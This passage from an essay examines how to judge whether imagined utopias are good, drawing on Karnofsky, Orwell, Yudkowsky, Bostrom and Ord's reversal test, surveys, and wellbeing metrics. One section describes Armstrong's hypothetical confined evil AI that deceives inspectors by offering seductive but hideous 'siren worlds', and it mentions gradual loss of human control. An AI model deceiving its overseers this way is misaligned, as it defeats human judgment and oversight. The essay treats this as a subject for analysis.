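Circumstances shape all wants, so that alone is no reason to dismiss one. A woman who learns to love the violin has also come to want what her life offers. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has objected that outsiders too readily call disabled people's satisfaction adaptive, when many disabled people are right that their lives are good. Anyone who says that the people of a happy future only think they are happy likewise risks ignoring those who know those lives best.

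Approval beforehand is no more reliable. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul imagines that your friends have all become vampires. They tell you that they love it and that you can't understand what it is like until you try it. Your present wants come from a human life and may be useless for judging a vampire's. Your friends now want what vampires want, so they might love it just as much even if becoming vampires had been a terrible mistake.

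The inhabitants' approval of a future is weaker evidence that it is good if people in a bad future would be likely to approve too. Suppose we think a future is equally likely to be good or bad, and that the inhabitants of a good one would approve of it with 95% probability. If the inhabitants of a bad one would approve with only 20% probability, learning that they approve should raise our confidence that the future is good from 50% to 83%. If a bad future produced so much contentment that its inhabitants would approve with 90% probability, their approval should raise our confidence only to 51%. Disapproval would then be more informative, since it should lower our confidence to 33%.

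Inhabitants' approval is better evidence that a future is good if they know about other ways of living, can leave, and sometimes do. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes such a future in *Visualizing Utopia*. Everyone starts in a waiting room with four doors, which lead to worlds ranging from the present without disease or hunger to one of constant pleasure. People live long enough to try every world about twice, for 60 or 70 years each time. They can remember the waiting room throughout, or forget it and find themselves back there after ten years, free to choose again.

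Someone who had lived in the worlds behind two of the doors could compare them better than someone who had lived in only one. But the order might matter, if a decade of constant pleasure left a person unable to want anything else. A fair trial would need people to enter the worlds in different orders, and we would still learn nothing about worlds that nobody had thought to include.

### Why described utopias put people off

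Karnofsky, in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, gives three reasons why people dislike utopias that might be good to live in:

- **They sound dull.** People get much of their satisfaction, humour and friendship from difficulties and conflicts, which a description of a perfect world tends to leave out.
- **They sound homogeneous.** A writer can describe only a few ways of life in any detail, and readers imagine that everyone has to live like that.
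- **They sound alien.** People value many things about their present lives that they couldn't list, so an unfamiliar world seems to lack something even when they can't say what.

Karnofsky tries this out on *Walden Two*, a novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner in which people work four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on art, sport and friendship. Individually, most of these arrangements sound like improvements. But as he reads on, Karnofsky pictures fake smiles, half-hearted tennis and a vague pressure not to complain. He suspects that Aldous Huxley needed less ingenuity than people think to turn a rich and peaceful society into the dystopia of *Brave New World*, because almost any future starts to sound dystopian when described in detail.

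George Orwell noticed much of this in "Can Socialists Be Happy?", an essay he published in the newspaper *Tribune* as John Freeman (1943). He thought Dickens, in his Christmas scenes, was almost the only modern writer to describe happiness convincingly. The Cratchits in *A Christmas Carol* enjoy their dinner so much because they are usually short of food. Writers who describe permanent happiness have no such contrast. Christian accounts of heaven offer gold, jewels and endless hymns, and the wise horses in *Gulliver's Travels* lead calm, reasonable and dreary lives. Orwell compared the inventors of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks happiness means not having toothache. He advised working out which direction society should move in, without describing the destination in detail.

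Yudkowsky begins *Serious Stories* (2009) by claiming that every utopia ever invented is, to some degree, a place where nobody would want to live. He blames this partly on the needs of fiction. Writing manuals teach that stories need conflict, and some add that every scene should end in disaster. A good life needs neither. Most people would be delighted by a year in which nothing went badly wrong, though few would want to read a novel about it. Still, Yudkowsky worries that a life of unbroken success might be painful in something like the way such a story is.

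*Eutopia is Scary* argues that a better future should disturb people because it is better, even if it has no hidden flaw. If Benjamin Franklin arrived in the present, he would probably agree that life had improved, but parts of it would still disgust and frighten him. Karnofsky makes a similar point about people from a thousand years ago. One could alarm them by truthfully saying that most people now live among strangers, leave their small children with other strangers every morning, and spend hours a day looking at pieces of glass.

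These arguments give people good reason to distrust their dislike of a described utopia, but not to ignore it. Yudkowsky himself warns against thinking that an idea must be right because it is shocking, since most possible changes would make things worse. A reader who finds Swift's horses dreary may have noticed that they don't seem to love anyone. It helps to ask whether the complaint is about the description or the life it describes. A happy marriage may sound dull in summary, but a world in which nobody is free to fall in love would lack something however well a novelist wrote about it.

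How people reach a future also affects how they see it. Karnofsky expects many good changes to seem alarming when people imagine everyone making them at once, but acceptable when different people adopt them step by step. This is partly because people can reject the changes that go badly. But small steps can also lead a society somewhere bad, as in Christiano's account of how people could lose control without a coup, so the fact that people easily accepted each step is weak evidence that the result is good.

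### Checking for attachment to the present

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a check for status quo bias in *The Reversal Test* (2006). Someone who thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would be bad should ask whether changing it in the other direction would be good. If they think that would be bad too, they believe the present level is about the best possible, and they should explain why. The main example is human intelligence. Many people object to raising it, but hardly any would like to lower it, and it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop at the ideal level.

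The solved world is a good case for this test because its critics object that nobody there would need anyone else's work. They should consider a world where people needed each other's work more than they do now, perhaps because harvests failed and people fell ill more often. If they would dislike that too, they have to explain why the present amount of need is about right.

Critics could offer several explanations. Human minds evolved in conditions where other people's help mattered, so they may work badly where it doesn't. The change might also greatly distress people who had built their lives around being useful. Or being needed might help people at moderate levels and mainly harm them at high ones. Bostrom and Ord accept that such explanations can succeed, but critics have to give reasons for them.

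The test also cannot establish that having no need at all would be best. If more need would be bad and the present level is not the best, it follows only that somewhat less need would be better. A critic could consistently welcome a two-day working week and reject the solved world.

Bostrom and Ord's second version, the double reversal test, can reveal a bias that remains after people have given their explanations. Suppose a crop disease is about to double the hours of farm work, and people build machines to keep the hours the same. Decades later the disease dies out. If people kept the machines, they would now work much less than before the disease. If they would not destroy the machines to get the work back, they probably don't think the original amount was ideal. They could object that scrapping machines is wasteful or that they would have adjusted by then, but these objections concern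 the drawbacks of change and would not show that the original amount of work was better in itself.

Neither version helps much in judging Mars, because living apart from half of humanity isn't a quantity whose present level evolution or luck happened to set. Stephen objects because the AI broke up his marriage, and he would object to that whichever way the world had changed.

### Futures selected for looking good

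In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky recalls trying to invent a better world for a work of fiction, one in which he would be out of place. He added every arguably good idea he could think of that offended him, such as keeping science secret so that people could enjoy discovering it. He then found the world so seductive that he began to wonder whether abolishing textbooks might be a good idea. He may have learned something or just talked himself into it.

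The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong described a more dangerous form of this problem in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014). He imagines an evil AI confined so well that it can only propose future worlds for people to inspect. If they approve of one, they get it. The AI answers every question honestly, so it can do harm only through its choice of worlds. It will therefore look for a siren world, which is irresistibly attractive on inspection and hideous in ways that the inspectors don't think to check. A siren world need not look perfect, and readers who have learned that good futures should be scary would be easy to fool with one that did not. Armstrong suspects that he could fall for one that seemed strange and frightening at first and then gradually revealed a deeper wisdom.

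Armstrong's argument holds even without the evil AI, because if siren worlds are possible, a search through enough worlds for the most attractive one may find one by accident. He also describes marketing worlds, which nobody designed to deceive but which score well because all their strengths are in the features that people look at.

Simple statistics show why a large search is risky. Suppose a future's appeal equals its true value plus an error, and that value and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Appeal then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of a million draws from a normal distribution is on average 4.86 standard deviations above the mean, so the most appealing of a million futures has an average appeal of about 4.86 × 1.41 = 6.9. Because value and error vary equally, half of that appeal is error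 on average.

| Futures compared | Appeal of the best-looking | Its true value | Its error | True value of the best future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

In this model, the best-looking of the million futures would be only half as good as it looked, but it would still be an excellent choice. Its true value of 3.4 is higher than that of all but about one future in 3,400, and picking the best-looking future from a larger set always gives a better result on average.

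That reassuring result assumes that errors follow a normal distribution, in which enormous errors almost never happen. Siren worlds are such errors, so if they exist, a distribution with more extreme values is a better model. If the errors instead follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of a million futures typically has an appeal of about 67, nearly all of it error. Its true value averages only about 0.06, so picking a future at random would have been about as good.

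Armstrong recommends searching less hard. People could decide in advance what would be good enough and accept any world that met that standard, instead of looking for the most attractive one. The table below gives the average true value of the chosen future under each policy.

| How people choose from a million futures | Normal errors | Errors with more extreme values |
|---|---|---|
| Take the most appealing | 3.4 | 0.06 |
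| Take any with an appeal above 2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

The modest policy gives up a good deal of value if errors are normally distributed, but prevents a disaster if they are not. People would rarely know in advance which case they were in, and this favours caution. However, a future 1.4 standard deviations above average is far from the best available. If Moorhouse and MacAskill are right that only a narrow range of futures is even mostly-great, a modest search will probably miss it, and a search hard enough to find it will also find the siren worlds. Better inspection would ease this conflict by making the errors smaller. Inspectors could look for particular things a description might leave out, such as unhappy digital servants, or ask people with different values to examine the same world.

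### What surveys show

Karnofsky collected descriptions of utopia, wrote some of his own, and asked several hundred people to rate them on a five-point scale. None averaged 4 or higher. The most popular was a world where everyone is rich, has strong friendships, and can do whatever they like as long as they don't interfere with anyone else. This surprised Karnofsky, because most of the participants were on the political left. A utopia he had written that centered on government got very low ratings.

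Single features scored much higher, with at least 4.5 each for "no one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and "there is no discrimination by race or gender". This fits Orwell's advice, since people can agree on a direction without agreeing on a destination. But rating features one at a time may make agreement look deeper than it is, because a person who rates the absence of conflict at 5 has not said what they would give up for it. All three features are also present in many of the futures that critics call failures.

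The utopias could get low average ratings even if everyone loved one of them. Suppose five equal groups of people rate five utopias, and each group gives a different utopia a 5 and the other four a 2. Every utopia then averages 2.6. Such results are a better argument for letting people live in different ways than for giving up on good futures.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber studied the value of utopia indirectly. They asked 2,507 people from the British and American public and British universities to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Participants said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or the last two. Only about a quarter of the control group chose the last two, which would mean that extinction adds more harm than the lesser catastrophe causes.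 The researchers told another group that humanity, if it survived, would have a very long future without war, crime or depression, with people much happier than today. About three quarters of that group chose the last two.

So most people seem to care about how good the long-run future would be, once they are prompted to think about it. But the researchers told participants that this future was better than the present in every way, so the answers can't show what people would count as better, or whether they would notice if such a future lacked something.

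In June 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults about AI. Half expected it to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and 5% expected it to make them better. For creative thinking, 53% expected AI to make people worse and 16% expected it to make them better. These predictions are about AI in the near future, and respondents weren't asked to judge a utopia. Still, the results suggest that concern about such losses is common among the public, and that many people would not judge an AI-made future by health and income alone.

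### Whether new measures of flourishing would notice

If people's reactions are unreliable, better statistics might help. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, propose judging AI systems by their effects on six dimensions of wellbeing: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary. They define spiritual wellbeing as a sense of meaning, hope and connection to something larger, with or without religion. They would combine people's reports about their lives with other data, such as rates of illness, time spent with other people and the state of wildlife.

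Ruan and colleagues also try to stop gains in one dimension from hiding losses in another. If five dimensions score 1 and relationships score 0.1, the average is still 0.85. Under their suggested rules, a project should not go ahead if it leaves any dimension below a threshold agreed in advance, however high the average. It should also not go ahead if some group suffers an unacceptable loss, or if a feasible alternative would do better. They stress that nobody has yet tested the framework in the field, and that others should add to the list of dimensions.

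A threshold can protect something only if someone measures it. Ruan and colleagues mention autonomy, learning and creativity in places, but their framework has no separate dimension for any of these, or for knowledge or achievement. It would therefore identify some failed utopias and miss others.

| Future | What the measures would probably record | Would they reveal what is missing? |
|---|---|---|
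| Yudkowsky's Mars after thirty years | Good health, happiness and close relationships | No, although a survey in the first week would |
| Experience machines used alone | Great happiness, but no contact with real people | Yes, if researchers record actual contact as well as loneliness |
| The solved world | Health, security and whatever purpose people report | Only if people say they lack purpose |
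| Banks's Culture | High scores, even for civic participation | No, because nothing measures whether citizens could overrule the Minds |
| Common-sense utopia with digital servants | High scores for every human group | No, unless the servants count as a group |

The experience machine is the most encouraging case because outside evidence could reveal what is missing. A person inside one would report a rich social life on a questionnaire, but a record of whom they actually met would be empty. Measures that don't rely on people's own reports are the best protection against adaptive preferences. They work only where researchers can say what a good life looks like from outside, which is easier for friendship than for meaning.

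The digital servants are a different problem, because if researchers leave them out, no choice of dimensions will show how they fare. Ruan limits her theory to humans and the natural world for now, but accepts that it would need revision if credible evidence of conscious AI appeared.

Even a complete list of dimensions would be better at finding absolute failures than at finding shortfalls from what was possible. Ruan and colleagues compare a project's effect on flourishing with what would have happened otherwise and with alternatives that people could feasibly choose. That is a sensible way to decide whether a company should adopt a new AI system. But common-sense utopia might have only a thousandth of the value it could have had because its people never thought of something much better. The better future would then not be among the alternatives, and every dimension could still pass its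 threshold.
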